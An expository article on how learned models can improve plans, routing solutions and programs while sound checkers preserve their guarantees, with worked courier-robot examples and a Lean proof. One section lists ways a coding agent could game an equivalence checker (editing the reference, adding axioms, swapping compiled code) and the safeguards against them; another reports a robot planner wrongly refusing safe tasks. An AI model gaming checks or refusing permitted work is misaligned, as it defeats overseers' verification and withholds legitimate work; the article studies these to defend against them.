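# How learned models can improve verified plans, programs and proofs without losing their guarantees

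## What a guarantee covers when part of the system is learned

Planners, theorem provers and compilers manipulate symbols according to explicit rules. A planner takes a description of what a robot can do and returns a list of actions that reaches a goal. A prover returns a proof, and a compiler turns one program into another that does the same thing. Because the rules are explicit, the output of such a symbolic component can come with a guarantee, for example that the plan reaches the goal. The output may still be slow, clumsy or incomplete. A learned model (a neural network, usually a language model) is good at proposing a shorter or faster version. But its proposals come with no guarantee, and changing even one step can invalidate the original guarantee.

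The techniques for using learned models to improve a system without losing its guarantees come mostly from formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs and machines. Automated planning has the simplest definitions and illustrates most of the ideas.

### Plans, invariants and refinement

A planning problem has an initial state, a set of actions and a goal. Researchers usually write it in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) describes the two files PDDL uses. The domain file lists the types of object, the facts that can be true of them and the available actions. The task file lists the particular objects, the initial state and the goal. The description of the actions is the planner's domain model, its only knowledge of how the world works.

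Nebel (2011), in *On the Compilability and Expressive Power of Propositional Planning Formalisms*, gives the formal definitions, which are short in their simplest version, STRIPS. An atom is a yes-or-no fact, and a state *s* is the set of atoms that are true. Each action *a* has preconditions pre(*a*), atoms it makes true, add(*a*), and atoms it makes false, del(*a*). The action is possible in *s* only if pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*, and it leads to the state

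*s*′ = (*s* − del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*).

A plan is a finite sequence of actions. It is valid if every action's preconditions hold when that action is executed and every goal atom is true at the end.

Take a courier robot that can hold two parcels. It starts at a depot, where both parcels and a badge are waiting, and it must take parcel 1 to room 1 and parcel 2 to room 2. It can drive directly between any two of the three places, but it needs the badge to enter room 2. A planner returns eight steps:

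| Step | Must be true beforehand | True afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Get badge | robot at depot | robot has badge |
| 2. Load parcel 1 | robot and parcel 1 at depot, a free slot | parcel 1 aboard |
| 3. Go to room 1 | nothing | robot in room 1 |
| 4. Unload parcel 1 | robot in room 1, parcel 1 aboard | parcel 1 in room 1 |
| 5. Return to depot | nothing | robot at depot |
| 6. Load parcel 2 | robot and parcel 2 at depot, a free slot | parcel 2 aboard |
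| 7. Go to room 2 | robot has badge | robot in room 2 |
| 8. Unload parcel 2 | robot in room 2, parcel 2 aboard | parcel 2 in room 2 |

Both goal atoms are true after step 8, so the plan is valid. Without step 1, the check would fail at "go to room 2". The plan is longer than necessary, since the robot had a free slot for parcel 2 on the first trip. A learned model could easily propose a shorter plan, which would then have to be checked.

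The goal is one kind of specification, a formal statement of what a plan, program or controller must do or must never do. Prohibitions matter as much as the goal. "Never be in room 2 without the badge" applies to every state along the way, so a goal that describes only the final state can't express it. In the courier's domain, the precondition on entering room 2 enforces this rule instead.

It does so for every possible plan, because "if the robot is in room 2, it has the badge" is an invariant: it holds at the start, and every permitted step preserves it. Proving this requires checking each action only once. The statement is true at the start because the robot is at the depot, not in room 2. Only "go to room 2" puts the robot in room 2, and that action requires the badge. No action takes the badge away. By induction, the statement holds after any sequence of permitted actions, whoever or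 whatever wrote the sequence. Suppose an engineer later adds an action "hand back the badge" that the robot can take anywhere. The eight-step plan stays valid, but the statement is no longer an invariant, so it is not guaranteed to hold for plans written later.

The remaining idea, refinement, means replacing an artefact with a more detailed or faster one that shows no behaviour the original forbids. For example, "load parcel 1" might become a series of arm movements. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, used refinement to build a plan checker. They began with a mathematical definition of a valid plan in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant whose small proof kernel checks every finished proof. The definition uses abstract sets, so a computer cannot run it directly. They replaced the abstract parts with algorithms, then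 replaced the sets with fast data structures, and proved that the answers stayed the same. The final theorem states that the fast program accepts a plan exactly when the problem is well formed and the plan is valid by the original definition. A reader can therefore learn what the program does from the definition, without studying the optimisations. The definition takes 50 lines, while the corresponding code in VAL, the C++ checker that most planning competitions use, takes 224, although the two tools support somewhat different features.

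### The parts of a guarantee

At its simplest, verification shows that a system M satisfies a property P. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) notes that people often add an explicit environment E, particularly for systems that react to their surroundings. If M is the code of a device driver, E might be a model of the operating system. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes a verifier that takes a model of the system, a model of the environment and the property, and returns yes or no. A "no" usually comes with a counterexample, a run of the system that violates the property, and some tools attach a certificate of correctness to a "yes". *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes much the same division for AI systems in general, with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier whose proof holds only relative to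 the world model.

Stated in full, a guarantee has the form: *this artefact meets this specification in this model, according to this checker.* Any of the four can be faulty even when the other three are correct.

Checking is meant to catch errors in the artefact itself. If a learned model drops "get badge" from the courier's plan, a working checker rejects the result and can identify the step that fails.

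A fault in the specification is harder to see. The courier's goal requires parcel 2 to be in room 2 but doesn't forbid leaving it in front of the fire door, so a plan that leaves it there passes.

The model of the world can also be wrong, for example if the corridor to room 1 closes for cleaning. This is less of a problem for ordinary programs. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) points out that their correctness is defined for a fixed and known machine, whereas a robot's designer knows its surroundings only in part. One remedy is a cautious model that allows more than can really happen. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for such a model where feasible. Seshia and colleagues doubt that it works for something like a car in rush-hour traffic, because it would produce too many false alarms to be useful. A model that allows too much is also a problem for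 the courier. If it allows the door of room 2 to jam at any moment and stay jammed, no plan can guarantee delivery.

Checkers have bugs as well. Abdulaziz and Lammich found that VAL treated certain distinct facts as identical. If an action needed P to hold of objects named OA and OB, VAL counted the requirement as met when P held of O and AOB, because both pairs of names spell OAOB when run together. They used this bug to construct invalid plans that VAL accepted. The usual competition problems had never exposed it.

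How much of the guarantee survives depends on which parts the learned model produces. If it writes only the artefact, the specification, the model of the world and the checker are unchanged. The learned model then stays outside the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold and that nothing else checks. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) write in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that "trust is placed in the specification and checker", not in the process that generated the artefact. A language model that also drafts the specification or the domain model is no longer outside the trusted base. Zheng and colleagues warn that a generated specification can be internally consistent and still miss the intended requirement, and checking plans against it will not reveal the error.

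### Checking is usually easier than finding

To validate the courier's plan, a program compares eight sets of preconditions with the current state and updates the state eight times. In general, the work grows with the number of steps times the work needed for each. A planner's job is much larger because *n* atoms allow up to 2^*n* states, or about a quadrillion for 50 atoms.

Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether a STRIPS problem has any plan is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long the computation takes. The PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and nobody has a fast general method for any of them. Nebel's proof that planning belongs in PSPACE uses a machine that guesses a plan one action at a time, checks each action as it goes, and remembers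 only the current state. *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS$_{1}^{1}$* (2026) recounts a proof that the problem stays PSPACE-complete even when each action changes one fact and has at most two preconditions.

These are worst cases, and *Structure and Complexity in Planning with Unary Operators* (2011) observes that planners succeed in many domains. In practice, though, finding plans is still harder than checking them. Corrêa and colleagues gave three leading planners 360 hard tasks, with half an hour and 8 GiB of memory per task, and the best planner, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234. When Abdulaziz and Lammich ran their verified checker on plans from 27 competition domains, the slowest check took about five seconds, and in 25 of the domains no check took more than 0.35 seconds.

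The asymmetry has limits, which affect what a learned model can safely improve. Some problems have only exponentially long plans, so even reading through a plan once takes a long time. More often, the difficulty is in proving something other than that a plan exists, which any valid plan already shows. Wang and Abdulaziz (2025), in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems*, explain that certificates showing that *no* plan exists, or that a given plan is the best possible, can be exponentially long in the worst case. So a checker can quickly confirm that a learned model's seven-step plan for the courier works, but this doesn't show that no plan is shorter. For the courier, a simple count shows it, since any valid plan must fetch the badge, load twice, drive twice and unload twice. In a larger problem, proving that no plan is shorter may take a great deal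 of computation.

Plans with loops, which may repeat actions until some condition holds, are even harder to check because a checker can no longer just go through a fixed list of actions. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* shows that evaluating a looping plan is, in general, as hard as deciding whether one exists.

### Sound checkers and untrusted proposers

A checker is sound if it never accepts anything that violates the specification, and complete if it never rejects anything that meets it. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a checker that rejects everything is sound. The bug with the object names made VAL unsound. VAL was also incomplete, because it sometimes rejected valid plans containing an action with no preconditions, such as the courier's "go to room 1", and it crashed on 111 of the competition instances. Corrêa and colleagues describe VAL as sound, which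 is incorrect for the version that Abdulaziz and Lammich tested, but the bug depends on a coincidence of names and probably did not affect the counts in Corrêa's paper.

A sound planner returns only valid plans, and a complete one finds a plan whenever one exists. Language models are neither sound nor complete, and until recently they were also poor at planning. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues argued in *Position* (2024) that language models could not plan by themselves and should instead propose candidates for external checkers to test. The first claim no longer holds for newer models. In Corrêa and colleagues' experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 tasks, more than any of the three planners, but used far more computing power. GPT-5 produced one valid plan of 1,729 steps.

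The second half has lasted because it never depended on how good the model was. If a system uses a model's plan only after a sound checker has passed it, every plan in use is valid. A worse model just needs more attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the system needs 1/*p* attempts on average, so a model that is right a tenth of the time needs about ten. Real attempts are not independent, and a model may keep repeating the same mistake. Kambhampati and colleagues tested an earlier generation of models, sending the errors VAL found back to the model for up to 15 rounds. The success rate reached 82% on Blocks World, a block-stacking puzzle, but only about 10% on a version with misleading names, although any plan that came out had passed VAL in both versions.

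Soundness therefore comes from the checker, while completeness depends on what the model proposes. Incompleteness matters less when the task is to improve something that already works. The courier robot already has a valid eight-step plan, so if every shorter proposal fails the check, it can run the old plan and lose only the time spent on proposals.

The same arrangement works with other untrusted proposers. Abdulaziz and Kurz (2023), in *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning*, built a planner around an unverified SAT solver, a program that searches for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. A verified program translates the planning problem into such a formula, and another checks that the solver's values satisfy the formula before turning them into a plan. If the solver reports that no such values exist, it must supply a certificate, which a verified checker examines. This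 check helps prevent an error they found when they compared their planner with Madagascar, a leading planner of the same type. Madagascar sometimes wrongly reported that no plan of a given length existed. A plan validator could not have caught this error, because there was no plan to validate. The extra assurance made their system slower, with a translation step that ran about ten times slower than Madagascar's.

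A guarantee can be enforced at three points. After the model has written a plan, program or proof, a checker can examine all of it and reject it if it fails. While the model is writing, constrained decoding can block any token (the word or word fragment a language model produces at each step) that would break a formal rule. While the system is acting, a shield can block or replace an unsafe action before a robot carries it out.

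## Editing a valid plan and checking the result

The simplest place to enforce a guarantee is after the learned model has finished writing. A system that already has a valid plan can ask the model for a cheaper one, check the answer, and carry on with the old plan if the answer fails. Repeated, this becomes a loop:

1. Keep the best valid plan so far. At the start, this is the planner's own plan.
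2. Ask the model for an edited version.
3. Simulate the edited plan action by action from the initial state. Check each action's preconditions on the way and the goal at the end.
4. If the edited plan is valid and cheaper than the kept plan, keep it instead. Otherwise, discard it and tell the model what went wrong.
5. Repeat until the time or money runs out, then execute the kept plan.

The kept plan is always valid and its cost never increases, which can be proved by induction. Write π₀ for the original plan, π*ₖ* for the plan kept after *k* rounds, and *c* for cost. The original plan is valid. Suppose π*ₖ* is valid too. The next round either keeps π*ₖ* or replaces it with a lower-cost plan that has passed the check. In both cases π*ₖ*₊₁ is valid and *c*(π*ₖ*₊₁) ≤ *c*(π*ₖ*). The proof doesn't depend on how the model works, so it holds even for a program that proposes random steps. If the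 cost is a number of steps, the kept plan can change at most *c*(π₀) times.

The proof holds only if the loop computes the cost itself and the robot executes exactly the plan that passed, starting from the state used in the simulation. A plan that begins at the depot, for example, is no use if the robot has already left. "Never worse" refers only to the cost that the loop measures, so if the loop counts steps, the new plan can still take longer.

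### Two edits to the courier's plan

Suppose the model proposes carrying both parcels on one trip. This edit moves "load parcel 2" forward and deletes the return to the depot, leaving seven steps. Another proposal also drops the badge, leaving six. The simulation runs as follows:

| Step | Seven-step plan | Check | Six-step plan | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Get badge | passes | Load parcel 1 | passes |
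| 2 | Load parcel 1 | passes | Load parcel 2 | passes, one slot was still free |
| 3 | Load parcel 2 | passes, one slot was still free | Go to room 1 | passes, no preconditions |
| 4 | Go to room 1 | passes, no preconditions | Unload parcel 1 | passes |
| 5 | Unload parcel 1 | passes | Go to room 2 | **fails, robot has no badge** |
| 6 | Go to room 2 | passes, robot has badge | Unload parcel 2 | not reached |
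| 7 | Unload parcel 2 | passes | | |

The loop keeps the seven-step plan because it ends with both parcels in their rooms. The loop discards the six-step plan and reports step 5 to the model.

That rejection depends on a single precondition in the domain model. If the engineer who described "go to room 2" forgot to require the badge, steps 5 and 6 pass and both parcels arrive. The loop then compares two valid plans, one with six steps and one with seven, and keeps the shorter one. Any planner can produce a plan that breaks a rule missing from the model, but a search for shorter plans is especially likely to, because skipping a precaution usually saves a step.

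Reporting the failing step affects how quickly the loop improves the plan, but not whether the kept plan is valid. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) explains that VAL reports whether a plan is valid and, if it isn't, the first action whose preconditions fail. In the courier example, this is enough for a model to put the badge step back. If the model had proposed the six-step plan while the kept plan still had eight steps, the loop would have accepted the repaired seven-step version.

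### Hard and soft critics

The LLM-Modulo framework, proposed by Kambhampati and colleagues in 2024, uses the same cycle of proposing and testing. A large language model (LLM) writes a candidate plan, and a bank of critics examines it. Hard critics check correctness, including preconditions, timing and resources. VAL can do this for problems in PDDL. Soft critics judge matters like style or the user's preferences, and can themselves be language models. The system returns a plan only when every hard critic has passed it, so a poor soft critic can let through an awkward plan but not an invalid one. A controller combines the critics' feedback into the next prompt. This feedback can range from "try again" to a list of every error, and some critics can suggest a replacement for part of the plan.

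The basic framework stops at the first acceptable plan. It becomes an improvement loop if it starts from a valid plan and has one more hard critic, which rejects any new plan that doesn't have a lower cost than the current one.

Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, tested the framework on four scheduling tasks, with up to ten rounds per problem. These were the success rates for GPT-4o, a leading model at the time:

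| Task | GPT-4o alone | With critics |
|---|---|---|
| Travel itineraries within a budget | 8.3% | 23.9% |
| Trips through several cities | 3.4% | 40.0% |
| Meeting friends around a city | 49.1% | 59.8% |
| Finding a time in shared calendars | 56.1% | 83.3% |

They also varied the feedback on the calendar task, using the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Telling the model only that its answer didn't work gave consistently worse results than listing the errors. Reporting just the first error worked about as well as reporting all of them. This suits plan checkers, because a simulation gives little reliable information about the steps after a failure. Asking for several candidates in each round raised the success rate from 61.6% to 87.4%.

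Every answer returned had passed the critics, but the critics had gaps. Gundawar and colleagues took the critics from the scoring code that came with the tasks. For calendars, that code accepted only one stored answer even when several meeting times would work, so they had to change it. In the task about meeting friends, the aim is to meet as many as possible, but the only critic apart from a format check tests for clashes of time and place. A plan that includes too few friends can therefore pass.

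### Whether language models can plan

In their 2024 paper, Kambhampati and colleagues claimed that language models can't plan, a claim that newer models have made outdated. They based it partly on tests in which only about 12% of GPT-4's plans were executable and reached the goal. Results fell further when they disguised the names of actions and objects, which makes no difference to a classical planner. They took this as a sign that the models were retrieving remembered plans.

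The same test now gives a different result. When Corrêa and colleagues replaced every name with a random string, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 of their 360 tasks, only 14 fewer than with the normal names. In four of the eight domains, the model often recognised a familiar puzzle from its structure, so memory may have helped there. In the other four, it never recognised the puzzle, yet it solved only seven fewer tasks in total with the random names. GPT models also improved on the tasks with normal names, from none solved by GPT-3.5 to 20 by GPT-4.1 and 205 by GPT-5.

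The 2024 paper also argued that language models can't check plans, and this claim has held up better, at least for small models. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested open models of up to 27 billion parameters on eight kinds of planning question and found that two separate abilities best explained the scores. The first is reasoning about single steps, which means judging whether an action is possible now and what state it leads to. It improved with larger models and longer reasoning. The second is reasoning about the whole space of states, which means judging whether a fact can ever become true and which facts are landmarks that every valid plan must make true at some point. It hardly improved. "Robot has badge" is a landmark in the courier's problem, so a model that is weak in this second ability may repeatedly propose dropping the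 badge. When the models had to judge whether a candidate answer was valid, they were right half the time on average. A simple classifier that read their internal activations was right 66% of the time, so the models had some relevant information that they failed to use. Frontier models may do much better.

A valid plan can also be inefficient. Corrêa and colleagues noticed that Gemini 3.1 Pro often solves block-stacking problems by putting every block on the table and building the goal from scratch, which can take more moves than necessary. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) measures the excess as an optimality gap, the extra cost divided by the lowest possible cost. The courier's original plan has a gap of (8 − 7)/7, or about 14%. An editing loop can shrink the gap but cannot prove that it has reached zero.

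*LeanPlan* (2026) gets that proof by having language models write the cost estimate that guides the search for a plan. The search algorithm A* explores states in order of the cost so far plus an estimate of the remaining cost. If the estimate is admissible, meaning it never exceeds the true remaining cost, the first plan A* returns is a cheapest one. For each of thirteen domains, language-model agents wrote an estimate and a proof that it was admissible, and the proof assistant Lean checked the proof. The resulting planner usually explored fewer states than Scorpion, a leading optimal planner, and solved more tasks overall. Every action must cost the same, and the proofs cover only tasks that satisfy certain assumptions about the domain, which the system checks. Within these limits, *LeanPlan* shows that a learned model can speed up optimal planning without weakening the guarantee of optimality.

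### Explaining why a plan failed

A model that is told only that its plan was rejected may give up on a task it could have done safely. *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with simulated household robots. Its system, VIRF, checks a language model's plan against formal safety rules. If the plan is safe, it goes ahead. If it is unsafe, VIRF returns it to the model with a report that traces the hazard to its cause, for example that the microwave is on, the pot is metal, and metal in a running microwave causes sparks. If the facts don't settle whether the plan is safe, VIRF asks the user, records the answer and checks again.

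A STRIPS checker never returns "unknown", because it treats every fact missing from the state as false. This assumption is harmless for the courier, but it would be a poor one for a robot that can't tell whether a bottle contains water or bleach.

The robots achieved 77.3% of their goals when the checker gave explanations and 63.4% when it only rejected unsafe plans. Neither version carried out a hazardous action. Much of the difference came from wrong refusals, since the system refused 20.2% of the safe tasks with explanations and 33.0% without. A baseline that had the diagnostic report but not the full loop achieved 76.8% of its goals, also without hazardous actions. Most of the benefit therefore probably comes from the report's content, and little from repeating the exchange, which fits the average of 1.1 corrections per task.

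The rate of zero hazardous actions was measured under favourable conditions and does not guarantee safety in kitchens. People had checked the description of each scene by hand, whereas the system's own vision pipeline was only 76.3% accurate in a separate test. Versions with a reduced set of rules let through hazards in 1.0% and 11.0% of cases, and the full system with a weaker planner did so in 1.3%. If the checker could detect every hazard that the benchmark counted, the weaker planner would have led to more refusals but no hazards, so some of those hazards were presumably outside the checker's rules or its description of the scene.

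### Giving the repair to a classical planner

A different program can fix a model's mistake. *R-PlanGPT* (Tummolo, Chiari and colleagues) pairs a neural network with LPG, a classical planner. The network learns from plans that LPG produced, then writes plans for new problems in the same domain. VAL checks each plan. If a plan fails, the system cuts it off just before the first error and gives the valid beginning to LPG as a starting point for its search.

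The first four steps of the courier's six-step plan are valid, and they leave the robot in room 1 with parcel 2 aboard and no badge. If LPG keeps those steps, the robot then has to return to the depot, fetch the badge, go to room 2 and unload. That makes eight steps, which is no better than the original plan. Repair makes a plan valid but may not improve it, so the system still needs the cost comparison.

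Tummolo and colleagues tested the combination in eight domains. Their score rises as a plan's cost approaches the best known and is zero for an unsolved problem. The network alone scored 147.07, LPG alone 172.95 and the combination 175.00. The repair step clearly helped the network, for instance raising the score in the logistics domain from 14.02 to 27.12. It is less clear that the network helped LPG, because the combination scored about 1% higher overall and LPG alone did better in five of the eight domains.

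A system that ran both and kept the better plan for each problem would have scored at least 180.17, the sum of the higher score in each domain. This would take more computing time, but it follows the editing loop's rule that a learned component never replaces a better plan the system already has.

### Choosing which part to change

A learned model can also be used for something much narrower than writing whole plans. *Planning by Rewriting* (2011) improves plans with a set of rewriting rules, each describing a change that is likely to help and always yields another valid plan. For the courier, one rule might apply when the robot goes back to the depot for a parcel but had a free slot throughout the earlier trip. The rule would load the parcel on that trip and delete the return. Once someone has proved that a rule preserves validity, the system can apply it any number of times without simulating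 each new plan.

*Learning to Perform Local Rewriting for Combinatorial Optimization* (2018) adds learning to this idea. One network scores each region of the current solution by how much changing it would help, and another chooses the rule to apply. The method covers job scheduling, vehicle routing and the simplification of mathematical expressions. If every rule preserves validity, a badly trained network wastes time on pointless rewrites but can't produce an invalid solution.

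Large neighbourhood search makes bigger changes by removing part of a solution, rebuilding it and deciding whether to keep the result. *Neural Deconstruction Search for Vehicle Routing Problems* (Hottung, Wong-Chung and Tierney, 2025) applies it to fleets that deliver from one depot, with a limit on what each vehicle can carry. A neural network picks 15 customers to remove from their routes. A simple algorithm then puts them back one at a time, each at the position that adds the least distance without breaking the limit, and opens a new route if no position works. The network also suggests the order in which to put customers back, but it can't overload a vehicle because the algorithm chooses the positions.

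Failed changes do little harm, so the training method doesn't penalize them. The network's reward is max(*c*(*s*) − *c*(*s*′), 0), where *s* is the old solution and *s*′ the new one. A change that makes the routes longer earns zero, so the network learns to try risky changes. The search may need hundreds of attempts on a good solution before one improves it.

The search also departs from the strict loop by sometimes accepting a slightly worse solution to escape a dead end, though it does so less often over time. The current solution stays valid but can get worse. The program therefore has to store the best solution separately to guarantee that the result is both valid and no worse than the starting solution.

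The reductions in cost were mostly small. All the main methods had the same time limit, and the neural one found the cheapest solutions in 11 of 12 settings. With 2,000 customers, its routes were 2.3% cheaper than those of HGS, a leading conventional solver. On two variants, one with delivery windows and one with optional customers, it beat an extension of HGS by 3.5% and 4.6%. Its lead over SISRs, a search method with hand-written removal rules, was much smaller, at below 0.1% with 2,000 customers and 0.2% to 0.3% with 500.

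To isolate the effect of learning, Hottung and colleagues replaced the network with a hand-written removal rule and left the rest of their search unchanged. Costs rose by 0.6% to 1.5%. Avoiding that increase could save a large delivery company a lot of money, but the network needs a graphics processor and took 5 to 15 days to train for most problem sizes.

A language model can avoid some of that expense by writing the removal rule as an ordinary program. In *VRPAgent* (2025), a language model generates such programs and an evolutionary search selects among them. The best ones beat human-designed rules on several routing problems. The generated code affects which customers are removed and the order in which they return, but a fixed procedure chooses their places, as *SPO* (2026) points out. *Revisiting Learning to Delegate* (2026) uses language models to write programs that decide which part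 of a large routing plan to solve again. Once such a program exists, the routing system runs without a language model.

Results are more mixed for multi-agent path finding, where many robots share a floor and no two may occupy the same spot or swap places. According to the survey *Where Paths Collide* (2025), learned components guide how paths are removed and rebuilt, while the rules against collisions stay outside them. So learning doesn't threaten validity here, but it may not help much either. *Reevaluation of Large Neighborhood Search for MAPF* (Tan, Luo and colleagues, 2024) compared learned and hand-written ways of choosing which robots to reroute. Hand-written rules gave the lowest final delays in 20 of 24 cases. Some earlier papers had reported the opposite, partly because they understated how well the hand-written rules perform.

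Speed explains much of this result. Rerouting a few robots is very fast, and one learned method spent between a third and almost half of its time on predictions, so the hand-written rules could try more changes in the same time. When Tan and colleagues counted rounds instead of seconds, even then that method chose better groups of robots on only two of six maps. Learning is more likely to help where each decision matters more. *Graph Attention-Guided Search for Dense Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2025) combines a neural network with search on very crowded floors and finds better solutions than search alone, by enough to justify the network's running time.

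Changing one part of a plan can also break another. If robot A must deliver a part before robot B can start assembly, a new route for A may make B's schedule invalid even if the robots don't collide. *Large Neighborhood Search for Multi-Agent Task Assignment and Path Finding* (2026), which uses no learned model, combines the new paths with the old ones and checks the constraints on all robots before updating anything. A learned editor needs the same check, however small its edit. Dropping the courier's badge, for example, changes the first step but causes a failure several steps later.

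### Flexible rules and learned checkers

Some systems let users weaken the acceptance test. VeriPlan, presented by Lee and colleagues in 2025, is a planning assistant for people without technical training. It translates their requirements into formal rules and tests a language model's plan against them with a model checker, a program that systematically explores a system's possible behaviours. Wu and colleagues note that it can show the user which rule a plan violates. Users can also set how strictly each rule applies. This makes sense for a holiday, where someone may decide to accept a late dinner. But the guarantee then covers only the rules that remain strict, so a courier company would not want a hurried employee to relax the badge rule.

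RepV, which Yang and colleagues introduced in the same year, replaces the checker with a learned one. A model checker first labels a set of example plans as safe or unsafe. A small network then learns to place plans in a space where a flat boundary separates the two groups. The side on which a new plan falls gives the verdict, and its position gives a probability that the verdict is correct. RepV can check plans against rules in everyday language that nobody has formalised, but some unsafe plans will pass.

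Even a small error rate in a learned checker becomes serious in an editing loop. Suppose the checker wrongly accepts 1% of invalid plans and its errors are independent. After 100 invalid proposals, the chance that it has accepted at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An invalid plan that skips a necessary step is also likely to score better than any valid one, so the loop will keep it and reject the valid plans that follow. If a sound checker exists but is slow, the system can filter proposals with the learned checker, then confirm each remaining plan with the sound one before keeping it.

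## Making a program faster with a proof that it still does the same

One simulation is enough to check the courier's plan because the plan starts from one known state. A program has to work on every input it might receive, and running it on a few inputs leaves the rest unchecked. When a learned model rewrites a program to make it faster, the check therefore has to cover all inputs at once.

Compilers face the same problem, because they also rewrite programs to make them faster. One solution is to prove the compiler correct. CompCert, a compiler for a large part of C, comes with a machine-checked proof that the code it produces behaves like the source program. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) points out that this proof has caveats and that CompCert has had bugs. The other solution is translation validation, which checks each output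 of an unproved compiler against its input. *Alive2* (Lopes, Lee and colleagues, 2021) does this for LLVM, which is used to compile C, Rust, Swift and other languages, because proving LLVM's 2.6 million lines of C++ correct was impractical.

Translation validation suits learned models because it compares two programs and ignores how the second one came about. Let *f* be the existing function, *f*′ a proposed replacement, and *t*(*f*′) the replacement's running time on a chosen set of inputs, the workload. The task is to

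minimize *t*(*f*′), subject to a proof that *f*′(*x*) = *f*(*x*) for every *x*.

The proof covers every input, but speed is measured only on the workload. If the workload is unrepresentative, the new function may be slow in practice, though its results will still be right.

### The old program as the specification

In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software*, Ye, Ghai and colleagues (2026) gave this task to coding agents, language models that can edit files and run programs. The agents worked in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant, so they could run a function and prove theorems about the same definition.

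Verified programming usually begins with a formal specification, which is hard to write well and can miss a requirement. Here the reference implementation (the existing program, kept unchanged) serves as the specification, since it already gives the required answer for every input. It can be slow, so its author can keep it simple and easy to read and test.

The drawback is that a replacement proved equal to the old program also keeps its mistakes. If the old program gets leap years wrong, the replacement gets them wrong in the same way.

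Requiring equality can also be too strict. Adding decimal numbers in a different order may change the last digit of the result, so requiring a proof of equality rules out the new order even when that digit doesn't matter. Ye and colleagues suggest allowing a bounded error, but a bound that is too loose would let a replacement drop behaviour that matters. Their study also excludes functions that read files or use the network, because Lean does not define what those operations do.

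### Checking the proof in a fresh copy

An agent with access to the whole codebase could cheat without doing any mathematics, for instance by editing the reference to match its own function. To prevent this, the acceptance checker takes the agent's new definitions and proofs and inserts them into a fresh copy of the original code. It then applies four tests:

- All existing code, including the reference, must be identical byte for byte, and the program must still build with the replacement in use.
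- The proof may use only Lean's three standard axioms. Otherwise an agent could add "*f* equals *f*′" as an axiom.
- The replacement must be ordinary executable code. Lean lets programmers attach separate compiled code to a definition, so an agent could otherwise prove one function correct and run another.
- Lean's kernel must check every step. Lean also offers a shortcut that settles a step by running compiled code, and the checker forbids it.

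The accepted theorem concerns the definitions in Lean. Lean's compiler and runtime still have to turn them into machine code correctly.

### A rewrite from start to finish

One of Ye and colleagues' example programs finds the length of the longest increasing subsequence of a list. A subsequence keeps the order of the list but may skip elements. For the list 3, 1, 4, 2, 5, one of the longest increasing subsequences is 3, 4, 5, so the program returns 3.

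The reference goes through the list and considers leaving out each element or taking it. It can take an element only if that element is larger than the last one taken. Write *R*(*L*, *p*) for the greatest number of elements it can take from list *L* when the last one taken was *p*, with *p* = none at the start. For an empty list, the answer is 0. For a list *xL*, which has *x* in front of *L*,

*R*(*xL*, *p*) = max(1 + *R*(*L*, *x*), *R*(*L*, *p*)) if *p* = none or *p* < *x*,

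*R*(*xL*, *p*) = *R*(*L*, *p*) otherwise.

If the list is increasing, the reference can take every element, so it explores 2^*n* branches for *n* elements, or more than a billion for a list of 30.

The agent's replacement starts at the end of the list and records, for each element, the length of the longest increasing subsequence that begins there:

| Element | Larger elements after it | Longest subsequence from here | Length |
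|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | none | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 2, 5 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 4, 5 | 2 |
| 1 | 4, 2, 5 | 1, 4, 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 4, 5 | 3, 4, 5 | 3 |

Each length is one more than the largest length already recorded for a larger element. Filling the table takes about *n*²/2 comparisons, or 435 for a list of 30.

Let *Q*(*L*, *p*) be the largest length in the table for *L*, counting only elements greater than *p*. Every element counts when *p* = none, and *Q*(*L*, *p*) = 0 if no element counts. The agent has to prove that *Q*(*L*, none) = *R*(*L*, none) for every list *L*.

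Induction on the list doesn't work with this statement. When the reference takes *x*, it goes on to compute *R*(*L*, *x*), and an assumption about *R*(*L*, none) is no help with that. The agent therefore proved a more general lemma:

*Q*(*L*, *p*) = *R*(*L*, *p*) for every list *L* and every *p*.

Both sides are 0 for the empty list. Now suppose the lemma holds for *L*, and put *x* in front. The table's new entry for *x* is 1 + *Q*(*L*, *x*). If *p* = none or *p* < *x*, this entry counts, so

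*Q*(*xL*, *p*) = max(1 + *Q*(*L*, *x*), *Q*(*L*, *p*)) = max(1 + *R*(*L*, *x*), *R*(*L*, *p*)) = *R*(*xL*, *p*).

The middle step uses the lemma for *L* twice, once with *x* and once with *p* as the last element taken. If *p* ≥ *x*, the new entry doesn't count, and the two sides reduce to *Q*(*L*, *p*) and *R*(*L*, *p*), which are equal by assumption. Setting *p* = none gives the theorem.

On the benchmark's 261 lists, the total time fell from 1.424 seconds to about 0.32 milliseconds, a speed-up of more than 4,000 times. The faster algorithm is standard, and Ye and colleagues describe the proof as the hard part.

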